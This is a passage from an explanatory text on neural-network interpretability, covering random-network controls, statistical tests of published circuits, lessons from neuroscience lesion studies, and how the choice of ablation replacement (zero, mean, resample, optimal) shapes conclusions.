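Importance need not be a matter of taste. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but argues that finding the best explanation becomes an objective problem once researchers have fixed the questions it must answer, the forms it may take, and the measure of error. According to the paper, anyone who objects that a network implements one particular algorithm, whatever people want to know about it, still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

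The paper also concedes that researchers can choose the three things so that a favoured explanation comes out best, and requires only that they report the choice. That requirement seems too weak for a test that is meant to be independent. If a circuit fails with a new contrast prompt, its discoverer can always reply, often fairly, that the new prompt poses a different question. The failure counts against the circuit only if the discoverer said beforehand which contrasts the claim covers.

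### Controls against chance

Researchers can at least test a method on a case where there is nothing to find, and check whether it produces an equally good result. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain as responding to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some locations passed by chance.

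**Random networks.** The counterpart of the dead salmon is a network with random weights. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and gets a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, then applies it to $B$ randomised copies and gets scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value, which is small when random networks seldom do as well as the trained one, is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

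With 20 randomised copies, none of which matches the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are small models that learn to read some property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the network. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain the information, because even random layers can pass along much of what is already in the words. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore doesn't separate what the network contributes from what was already in its input.

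A random network is harder to use as a control for circuits, because it has little or no behaviour for a circuit to preserve. Calculating normalised faithfulness may then mean dividing by almost zero, in which case *CircuitKIT* marks the result as invalid. Randomising only a few layers, or using a partly trained version of the model, might avoid this. Beating a random network is also a minimal test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. A circuit that passes is unlikely to owe its score to the architecture and input alone, but the trained network may contain several circuits that would score equally well.

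In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used random networks to test sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. For each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, a language model read passages that activated the feature and wrote an explanation of it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. Researchers often take accurate judgments as a sign that a feature is interpretable.

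In the largest model, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for each word every time it occurred, the scores fell nearly to chance. So the score does measure something, but untrained networks can produce it too. It may be enough that each word has a consistent vector, since features of the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In later layers, features of the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues stress that features from trained models may still be real, and their result shows only that a high average score is not evidence of this.

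Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the direction of every feature at random and trained only the part that determines when each feature is active. In another, the directions could move a little from their random starting points. In a third, they fixed at random what activates each feature. These restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They also did as well on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The last result matters most because that test intervenes on the model, and one might have expected an intervention to show which features were arbitrary.

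The version with slightly movable directions is only partly random. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning in a space where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Still, the comparison makes it hard to cite these scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

The most common control for a circuit is a random set of connections of the same size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used this control in four models, on circuits that distinguish living things from non-living ones. Each circuit was tested at the size where it first reached 85% faithfulness. The random circuits were less faithful by 86 to 94 percentage points, and ablating them did much less damage than ablating the animacy circuits. This rules out the possibility that any large enough set of connections would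 work.

A circuit is unlikely to fail this test, though. A small random set of connections may not contain an unbroken path from the input to the output, and the search picked its connections because they scored well. A search that exploited a flaw in the score would beat random circuits as easily as one that found the real mechanism. A more demanding control is to run the search on a network that cannot do the task, as Conmy and colleagues did with their reset networks.

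### The hypothesis tests of Shi and colleagues

In 2024, Shi and colleagues went beyond random controls and tested published circuits against a description of an ideal one. They proposed that an ideal circuit performs as well as the full model, contains everything the model uses for the task, and has no unnecessary connections. For each property, their null hypothesis, or default assumption, was that the circuit has it. They reject this assumption only if the data would be very unlikely were it true; otherwise, the circuit passes.

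**Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit $C$ should be about as likely to outscore the full model $M$ as the other way round. With $s$ as the task score, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \left| P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1$$

A circuit that outscores the model on 45% of prompts is within the tolerance, but one that does so on 20% is not. The test depends only on how often the circuit does worse, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt will fail.

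**Independence.** If the circuit does all the work, then what remains after its removal should know nothing about the task. Its score on a prompt should therefore be statistically independent of the full model's score:

$$H_0: s(M \setminus C) \perp s(M)$$

Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two scores, then shuffled one set of scores many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. This test is strict because the scores can be related even if the remainder does the task badly. For example, they will be related if long sentences are harder for both the model and the remainder.

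**Minimality.** Removing any connection $e$ from the circuit should change its score by more than removing a useless connection would. The difficulty is knowing which connections are useless. Shi and colleagues added a random path from input to output to the circuit, removed one of the newly added connections, and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. If $\delta(e)$ is the change from removing $e$ and $\delta(r)$ the change from removing a random addition, the null hypothesis is

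$$H_0: P\big(\delta(e) > \delta(r)\big) > 0.9$$

They tested this for every connection, using a stricter threshold when there were more connections to test, to avoid repeating the salmon study's mistake. The circuit fails if the data refute the hypothesis for even one connection.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belong to small transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from code, so the correct circuits were known. One of these reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x". The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, comes from a two-layer model without MLPs. The docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in Python documentation, comes from a four-layer model without MLPs. The IOI and year-completion circuits come from GPT-2 small.

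| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit outscored the model) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Year completion | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

The Tracr circuits pass the equivalence test by definition because they perform identically to their models. Neither ever outscores the other, so the statistical test cannot run. The docstring entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main results list the circuit as minimal, but according to its appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits pass the minimality test, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections stand out from random ones.

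None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed all three tests. This fits the survey by Barez and colleagues, which reports that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time. The failures of minimality were substantial, as Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the year-completion circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

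Shi and colleagues also ran two easier tests against random circuits built from complete input-to-output paths. The IOI and year-completion circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which is much stronger evidence than being more faithful than random circuits of equal size. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could overlap with the circuit being tested, this still held for all but the docstring circuit.

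Unlike a faithfulness score alone, these tests set a threshold that a circuit can fail to meet. The score of 0.2 that Shi and colleagues quote for the IOI circuit means little unless we know what other circuits would score. The independence and minimality tests also check properties that most searches do not optimise for.

A circuit may pass one of the three strict tests only because there were too few data to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of 40 sequences.

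All the tests also depend on ablation, because running a circuit alone, or the network without it, requires overwriting some of the network's activations. Conmy and colleagues had found the induction circuit with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues tested it the same way. But Wang and colleagues had defined the IOI circuit by replacing activations with averages, while Shi and colleagues tested it using activations from single contrast sentences. This mismatch may explain part of the difference between the two circuits' results.

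The choice of ablation can change the result. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a contrast prompt, ablating the entire model did less damage on the IOI and year-completion tasks than ablating the circuit alone. This should not happen if damage measures how much of the mechanism has been removed. The likely explanation is that a fully ablated model gives its normal answer to the contrast prompt, whereas a partly ablated model runs on a mixture of activations from two prompts. The anomaly disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead.

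## What can lesion studies show, in brains and in networks?

Ablating parts of a neural network is a recent form of the lesion study. In the 1860s, Paul Broca traced the loss of articulate speech to damage to one brain region. According to *A robust role for motor cortex*, a review of research on movement, his work established a long tradition of linking the location of a brain injury to the deficits that follow. Neuroscientists have since found many ways such links can mislead. Several also apply to artificial networks, where one of them is harder to deal with.

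### The logic of a lesion

A brain region can be active during a task that does not depend on it. In an example from He et al., parts of the prefrontal cortex are active when people deceive, but researchers still debate whether these regions cause the behaviour. Recording a region's activity can't provide evidence of a causal link, but finding that damage to the region destroys an ability can.

Neuropsychologists look for dissociations because they can learn little about any one ability from a lesion that destroys them all. In a single dissociation, damage harms one ability and spares another. For example, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of patients with damage confined to the brain's language areas. These patients had serious trouble with language, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other people's beliefs remained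 largely intact.

A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other. For example, a cash register with a failing power supply might still light its display but be unable to open its drawer, because the drawer needs more current from the same supply.

A double dissociation requires a second case with the opposite pattern. Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington studied one half of a famous example, a patient known as K.F. He could repeat back only one or two digits, but he learned and retained new material normally over longer periods. Patients with severe amnesia can repeat a normal string of digits but retain almost nothing new. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain both patterns, since each task would have to be harder than the other. Shallice examined this form of inference in detail in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*.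 He did not think a double dissociation proved that two systems were separate, because some systems without separate parts might also produce one.

The words "necessary" and "sufficient" are easy to mix up in lesion studies. If everyone with damage to a region has a symptom, the lesion is sufficient for the symptom, and the region is necessary for the function. The lesion is necessary for the symptom if everyone with the symptom has that damage. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, point out that a lesion can be sufficient for a symptom without being necessary for it. Reading aloud, for example, requires vision, language and control of the mouth. Damage to any of these can prevent it, so no single lesion is necessary for the loss of reading aloud.

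Strokes are also poor experiments because the damage follows the brain's blood vessels. Two regions that share a blood supply tend to be damaged together, so the loss of one may correlate with a symptom that only the loss of the other causes. In animals, experimenters can choose the site of the damage, but the older surgical methods also destroy nerve fibres that merely pass through it. Some neurotoxins kill the cells in an area and leave the passing fibres intact.

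Experimenters test sufficiency by stimulating a region instead of silencing it. Much of this work is on area MT of the monkey's visual cortex, where each neuron responds best to motion in a particular direction. Monkeys watch a noisy field of moving dots and report whether the overall motion is left or right. When experimenters apply a weak electric current to neurons that prefer one direction, the monkeys choose that direction more often. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) ran the opposite test in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*. They used optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light by adding a gene, to suppress small clusters of MT neurons with a laser. The monkeys then chose the neurons' preferred direction less often. The effect was modest, equivalent to changing the strength of the motion by about 2 percentage points even when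 the laser cut activity by more than 45%. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, because a general disturbance of vision would not push choices in opposite directions depending on the intervention.

### How local damage misleads

A lesion can stop healthy tissue elsewhere from working, an effect neurologists call diaschisis when it is temporary. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues recorded this as it happened in zebra finches. A brain region called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the bird's song. The researchers used an electric current to destroy Nif tissue on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's background activity immediately dropped dramatically, and some of their first songs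 afterwards were badly degraded. The background activity recovered within hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. Anyone who tested the birds only on the first day would have concluded that Nif helps to produce the song.

A lesion can also cause permanent damage elsewhere in the brain. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, note that removing the primary auditory cortex causes part of the thalamus that sends it signals to degenerate. This happens so reliably that researchers treat the degeneration as a sign that the lesion worked. Any hearing deficit that follows may therefore result from the loss of either structure.

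In 1966, James Sprague reported that removing the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains stopped them responding to objects in the opposite half of their field of view. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head, on the other side of the brain. The cats began turning towards objects in the blind half again, so the first lesion had not destroyed all the machinery for the response. The usual explanation is that the colliculus on the side of the first lesion was intact but suppressed, and that the second lesion removed a source of the suppression.

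Seghier and Price trace such observations back to Karl Lashley, who noted seven decades ago that further lesions can reverse a deficit. They also quote Grobstein's conclusion that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour but cannot prove it necessary. If the behaviour survives a lesion, the remaining circuitry must be enough to produce it, but that circuitry may still be capable of producing the behaviour even if it fails, as Sprague's cats demonstrated. Seghier and Price accept this only in part, arguing that researchers can still infer necessity when the link between lesion and symptom is stable over time and consistent across individuals.

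Silencing a small patch of tissue also changes the activity around it. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) used light to suppress excitatory neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex, and recorded from neurons about 0.3 millimetres away, where the light did not reach. Of the neurons there whose activity changed, 42.5% became less active at every level of image contrast, and the rest became more active at some or all levels. The monkeys became consistently worse at detecting the image only when activity fell at both sites. Without the recordings from the second site, Andrei and colleagues might have attributed this variation in behaviour to the neurons they had silenced.

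Silencing some brain cells can also make others active immediately. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, a review of research on memory, describes an experiment on mice by Trouche and colleagues. They tagged the 6% of cells in one part of the hippocampus that had been active in a place where the mice received cocaine. When they silenced those cells, previously quiet cells became active, and the mice later lost their preference for the place. The change in behaviour may be due as much to the new activity as to the loss of the old.

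### Recovery and spare routes

A lesion may have no lasting effect because another structure can do the same job, which biologists call degeneracy. The control of rapid eye movements is a well-studied case. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two structures with direct connections to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, namely the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Stimulating either one triggers an eye movement. After the permanent loss of one, an animal has only a passing deficit, but after the loss of both, the deficit persists. Someone who lesioned one structure at a time and tested the animals a few months later would have found neither of them necessary. (Whether to remove many components at once is also a question for artificial networks, and a later section takes it up.)

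Vision also has spare routes, since several pathways from the eye reach other visual areas without going through the primary visual cortex. Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, report that those areas keep 20% to 80% of their earlier responsiveness after damage to the primary visual cortex, and that some patients can still discriminate motion or categorise objects. These abilities show what the other routes can do, but not how much they contribute to vision in a healthy brain.

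*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains that a behaviour may recover after a lesion either because the lesioned area was never directly involved in it or because another area has compensated for the loss. The recovered system may also work differently from the original. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds. This disrupted the song for 30 to 90 days, after which the birds sang much as before, although some of HVC's activity was still abnormal.

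### Temporary and permanent inactivation

Temporary inactivation gives the brain little time to compensate, but it can impair behavior that animals can still perform after permanent loss of the same area. Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five of them. The rats' performance dropped sharply. Two of them later received larger doses and managed only a few single presses, none of which earned a reward. Yet earlier work had shown that rats can still perform the learned sequence after permanent lesions of the motor cortex. The researchers later lesioned one of the injected rats, and ten days after the operation it performed as well as before. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discovery began by accident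 when an injection damaged one animal's motor cortex.

The finches showed the same discrepancy. After muscimol injections into Nif on both sides, adult birds produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of juveniles learning to sing. Injections of the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC probably did not cause the change in song. But birds with permanent lesions of Nif on both sides sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

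Otchy and colleagues explain both cases by distinguishing permissive from instructive roles. An area is permissive if other circuits need its activity to function but get no essential information from it, like the register's power supply. It is instructive if it contributes information or computation that the system can't get elsewhere, like the register's adding unit. The researchers suggest that HVC depends on steady excitation from Nif and that, when this stops, HVC's neurons gradually adjust until they can work without it. A computer model of HVC with this kind of adjustment reproduced both the breakdown and the recovery.

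Slonina and colleagues point out that recovery after a lesion doesn't prove an area was permissive, because another circuit might have taken over an instructive role. Otchy and colleagues have good evidence against this in their own experiments. The animals' movements and songs were highly individual, and they returned in their old form without any practice. A newly learned substitute would be unlikely to match the original so closely.

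Temporary inactivation doesn't entirely prevent compensation, either. In the experiments by Fetsch and colleagues, the laser's effect on the monkeys' choices faded over tens of minutes within each session. The effect was also largely absent when the dots and the accompanying suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds.

### Do dissociations reveal separate parts?

David Plaut showed in 1995 that even a clean double dissociation, without any of these problems, need not reveal two separate modules. He studied an artificial network that he and Shallice had built to convert written words into meanings and then into pronunciations. The network had learned abstract words and concrete ones, such as names of objects. The concrete words had more features of meaning. One pathway led from letters to an approximate meaning, and "clean-up" units then pulled that towards the nearest exact meaning.

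In Plaut's network, damage to the first pathway harmed abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more. Every word used both pathways, but concrete words, with their richer meanings, relied more on clean-up. It would therefore be wrong to draw the usual conclusion that the network had one module for each kind of word. Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size in the same place, which differed only in the connections they happened to destroy. Their effects varied enough to cast doubt on conclusions drawn from single patients.

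Double dissociations are still useful despite Plaut's result. The lesions showed that the two pathways contributed differently. The mistake would have been to name each pathway after the words most impaired by damaging it. A double dissociation is evidence that two parts of a system are not interchangeable, but finding out what each part does takes further experiments.

Alex Gomez-Marin raised a broader objection in a 2017 chapter, *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior*. Neuroscientists often call a circuit "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour if silencing it stops the behaviour and activating it triggers the behaviour. He argued that this is misleading at best, because researchers present the effect of an intervention as an explanation of the behaviour. The phrase also overstates the results. In logic, if one thing is necessary and sufficient for another, the two always occur together.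 The experiments show only that the behaviour stopped under one kind of silencing and appeared under one kind of stimulation, in an animal whose other circuits were working.

Defenders of these methods have mostly responded by claiming less. Seghier and Price prefer to call a region "critical", and treat a lesion as a cause if it makes the symptom more probable:

$$P(S \mid L) > P(S \mid \text{no } L)$$

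Here $S$ is the symptom and $L$ the lesion. They would establish this over large samples of patients, to separate the damage that matters from the damage that happens to accompany it. Fetsch and colleagues accept that causal evidence can be less decisive than it appears, and they propose starting from a theory. For the moving dots, the theory is that the brain subtracts the activity of neurons preferring one direction from the activity of those preferring the other, and accumulates the difference until it reaches a decision. Stimulating one group should then speed up choices in its preferred direction and slow down choices in the opposite one. Earlier experiments had found both effects. These results are some evidence of what the neurons contribute, because many other theories would have predicted only that the animal's choices would change.

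### Selective units in image classifiers

Early ablation studies of artificial networks took up a question from neuroscience, which is whether units that respond selectively are the important ones. Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), tested this in networks that classify images. They measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

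$$\text{Selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had little impact. In two kinds of larger image network, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

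The measure of damage was overall performance, though, which can hide specific effects. Zhou and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), measured accuracy separately for each class and found that some units mattered a lot for a few classes. As a control, they rotated the network's activations at random, which keeps the same number of directions but mixes the units together. Ablating a real unit usually reduced accuracy on its worst-affected class more than ablating a mixed direction did. The difference in overall accuracy was small.

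Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), report that ablating a selective unit can lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others, so average accuracy hardly changes. The class that loses accuracy is not always the one to which the unit responds most. They add that ablating units in a finished network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units to learn. Lesions in adult animals have the same limitation. The rats, for example, need motor cortex to learn the lever sequence but not to perform it afterwards.

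### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a standard neuroscience procedure, called a localiser, to large language models. To find the language areas in a person's brain, researchers scan the person while they read sentences and while they read strings of made-up words, then select the areas that respond more to sentences. The team gave each of 18 models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They counted each number in the output vector of each layer block as a unit, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by how reliably their activation was higher for sentences, and called the top-ranked units the model's language network.

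They then ablated these units in ten models and tested grammar and general language understanding. For comparison, they ablated three random sets of the same size from each model's remaining units. Removing the top 0.125% of language units, about 160 in the Llama model, lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% of the language units ablated, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with a string of repeated "fool"s, whereas with 1% of random units ablated it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog."

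This design avoids the circularity of most circuit studies because AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units by comparing activations, then tested them by measuring the damage from ablation on other material. The test can also fail, as it did in most models for two other localisers, one for the brain network that handles demanding tasks and one for the network involved in understanding other people's beliefs. For each localiser, they ablated the top 1% of units in ten models. Only three models lost more accuracy on hard maths problems than random ablation would explain, and only four showed the corresponding effect on questions about beliefs.

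It is less clear whether the language units are a language network. Hanna and colleagues argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that the localiser may have found outlier neurons instead. AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated units by setting them to zero, which can push a model's activations far outside their normal range. If the top-ranked units include a few with unusually large activations, zeroing those could break the model regardless of their function. A small random sample would seldom include any of them, so the random control can't rule this out. Jamaa and colleagues used the units with the lowest activations as a second control in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), but these are even less like outliers than random units are. A better control for this objection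 would be units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment could not reproduce the dissociation that makes the human case persuasive, in which people with damaged language areas can still do arithmetic. A language model receives every task as text, so a model that can't process sentences fails at everything.

A narrower target makes specificity easier to test. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located units that respond to particular grammatical phenomena. Ablating the top 1% of units for a phenomenon reduced performance on it by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. The effects were not significantly larger for phenomena that recruited the same units more consistently across different sets of sentences. This is consistent with Morcos and colleagues'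 finding that a unit's response pattern is a poor guide to how much removing it will hurt performance.

### A table of damage

The natural way to test specificity in a network is to ablate several circuits one at a time and measure accuracy on every task after each ablation. The following table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, using invented numbers.

| Ablated | Verb agreement | Arithmetic | Indirect objects |
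|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-agreement circuit | 40 | 22 | 3 |
| Arithmetic circuit | 2 | 45 | 4 |
| Indirect-object circuit | 30 | 41 | 35 |
| Random components, same number | 1 | 18 | 2 |

Lesioning the verb-agreement circuit lowers arithmetic performance by only 4 points more than random damage does. Random damage alone causes an 18-point drop, so arithmetic is fragile in this model. Lesioning the indirect-object circuit lowers performance on its own task by 35 points, but it harms the other two tasks almost as much or more, so the circuit probably contains something the model needs for many purposes.

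A double dissociation in such a table is a crossover within the columns. Ablating the verb-agreement circuit costs 40 points on agreement, compared with 2 for the arithmetic circuit. On arithmetic, the order reverses, with 22 and 45. Statisticians summarise the pattern as an interaction. If $D_{A,b}$ is the damage to task $b$ from ablating circuit $A$, then

$$I = (D_{A,a} - D_{A,b}) + (D_{B,b} - D_{B,a})$$

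For these two circuits, $I$ is (40 − 22) + (45 − 2), or 61. If one task loses a fixed number of extra points under any ablation, those points cancel out. However, a positive interaction doesn't establish that both circuits are specific. For verb agreement and indirect objects, $I$ is (40 − 3) + (35 − 30), or 42, and 37 of those points come from the first circuit.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) located neurons selective for Chinese or for English in 17 models, ablated the top fraction, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting 44 held-out sentences in each language. The interaction between which neurons were ablated and which language was tested was significantly positive in all 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons worsened prediction of Chinese significantly more than prediction of English in every model, but the corresponding result for English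 was not reliable. When the study chose the neurons by a different method, this asymmetry reversed. The safest conclusion is that the models use at least partly different neurons to process the two languages. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that one language is easier to localise than the other.

Two circuits may also share components for good reasons, in which case the theory predicts some damage outside the target task. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) made such predictions in 20 models for units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs. Ablating these units should harm performance on tests of that ability and on pragmatic tasks, which require working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For both, the damage should be greater than from ablating the least active units. Performance on basic language tests should stay intact. The study concluded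 that the two abilities share units to a non-trivial degree. Results are much harder to explain away when researchers record their predictions before running the experiment than when they only interpret the results afterwards.

When a search has selected a circuit by its effect on one task, the informative ablation results are those on tasks the search did not use. These results come closer to an independent test of the circuit, and the researcher only needs to run the same ablated model on more prompts to get them.

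The results of a lesion study depend on the tasks used to test for impairment. Slonina and colleagues describe experiments where animals had to distinguish rising tones from falling ones. Damage to the auditory cortex impaired them severely when both kinds of tone covered the same range of frequencies. When the ranges overlapped only partly, the animals could rely on the first or last frequency alone, and the impairment was mild. Similarly, if a language model can solve an arithmetic test by recalling common sums, removing its arithmetic circuit will seem to have little effect. Even when removing a part impairs only one task, that doesn't prove the part is dedicated to it. Researchers who removed single transistors from a simulated microprocessor found some whose loss stopped only one of three video games, though no transistor exists to run a particular game.

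### What is different about a network

Many of the practical problems of brain lesions disappear in an artificial network. A researcher can overwrite exactly one activation, with no drug to spread and no passing fibres to cut, and can repeat this for every component. The ablation is fully reversible, so the same model can process the same sentence with and without it, and differences between individuals or days can't affect the comparison. Otchy and colleagues operated on 11 finches to get four with nearly complete lesions of Nif. In a network, repeating an ablation on thousands of prompts takes only computing time, and so does repeating it with random variations, as Plaut did.

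Remote effects still occur in an artificial network, because every later component receives the altered signal. But the researcher can record every component, whereas Andrei and colleagues could sample only a few hundred neurons. With path patching, the researcher can also confine the change to a single path, which nobody can do in a living brain.

Degeneracy is also still a problem, because other components can respond differently to an ablation within the same run. The backup heads in the IOI circuit do this, much like the quiet cells in the mouse hippocampus. But the network can't recover through practice or by adjusting its sensitivity, because its weights don't change unless someone trains it again.

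Fixed weights make results easier to reproduce, but they also prevent a network from recovering after an ablation, which removes a source of evidence. Recovery showed that Nif was permissive, because the birds were singing normally two days after losing it. Every ablation of a network is more like a muscimol injection than a permanent lesion, because later components must immediately work with inputs unlike those in training. If the behaviour fails, the component may have supplied essential information, or it may only have kept the later components within their normal range. Retraining the network after the ablation might let it recover, but it might do so by learning a new way to do the task, and the researcher would face the same ambiguity as with a recovered animal. Researchers can instead replace the component's activation with something that removes its information but keeps the rest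 of the network working normally.

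## Does it matter what a removed component is replaced with?

Removing a component from a neural network means replacing its activation with another value, because later layers still require an input there. Every ablation therefore compares the normal activation with a substitute, and the same component can be essential when compared with one substitute and irrelevant when compared with another.

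Suppose a component's activation stays between 2.4 and 2.6 on every input, and a later component multiplies it by 2 and adds the result to the output. The first component then normally contributes between 4.8 and 5.2. Replacing its activation with zero (zero ablation) lowers the output by about 5, while replacing it with the activation from another input (resample ablation) changes the output by at most 0.4. If the right answer requires a contribution of at least 3, the component is necessary under zero ablation but unnecessary under resample ablation.

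Both results are correct. Zeroing tests whether the model needs the steady 5 units, and swapping tests whether it needs the small variation between inputs. (A later section describes a study of groups of neurons in which zeroing and resampling disagree.)

### What each replacement removes

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including whatever is the same on every input. It suits the question of what is needed to produce a behaviour from scratch. But zero has no special meaning for most components. The activation in the example is never close to zero, so later components might respond to a zero in ways unrelated to the missing information.

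Mean ablation removes what varies across the averaged inputs and keeps what they have in common. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use the IOI task to explain how this differs from zero ablation. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit it finds will include the components that supply that information. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps the information, so it will find only the components that determine which name comes next. The choice of sentences matters as much as the decision to average. In the comments on a LessWrong post of the same title about this work, a reader pointed out that averaging over general web text should work just as well as zero ablation for finding the components that signal a name, and the researchers agreed.

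Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The replacement is therefore a value the component really produces, which zero or the mean may not be. But it also carries information about the other input. A head that normally signals "Mary" might now signal "Alice", which can do more harm than no signal.

The other input may be a random one from the same task or a matched contrast prompt. A matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so it disturbs the model less, but the replacement still carries some information about the original prompt. Researchers also have to devise matched prompts for each task, and for many behaviours there is no obvious way to do it.

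### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose to measure a component's importance by the best performance the model could have achieved without it. They distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage: deletion, which removes the information the component carried about the input, and what they call spoofing, which inserts false information. With spoofing, the model may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They want to measure deletion and exclude as much spoofing as possible.

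Their method replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big) \big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts for the task, $M(x)$ is the full model's output, and $M_A(x, a)$ is its output when component $A$ has the value $a$ on every prompt. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it step by step with gradients. The component's importance is the average loss that remains.

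Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. A constant contains no information about the particular prompt, so optimal ablation deletes as much of that information as zero or mean ablation does. It also never does more damage than they do, because zero and the mean are both constants. Nor does it do more damage than resampling from random prompts does on average, because that average is taken over many constant replacements, none of which does less damage than the best constant. This guarantee doesn't extend to matched contrast prompts, because their replacement values depend on the original prompt.

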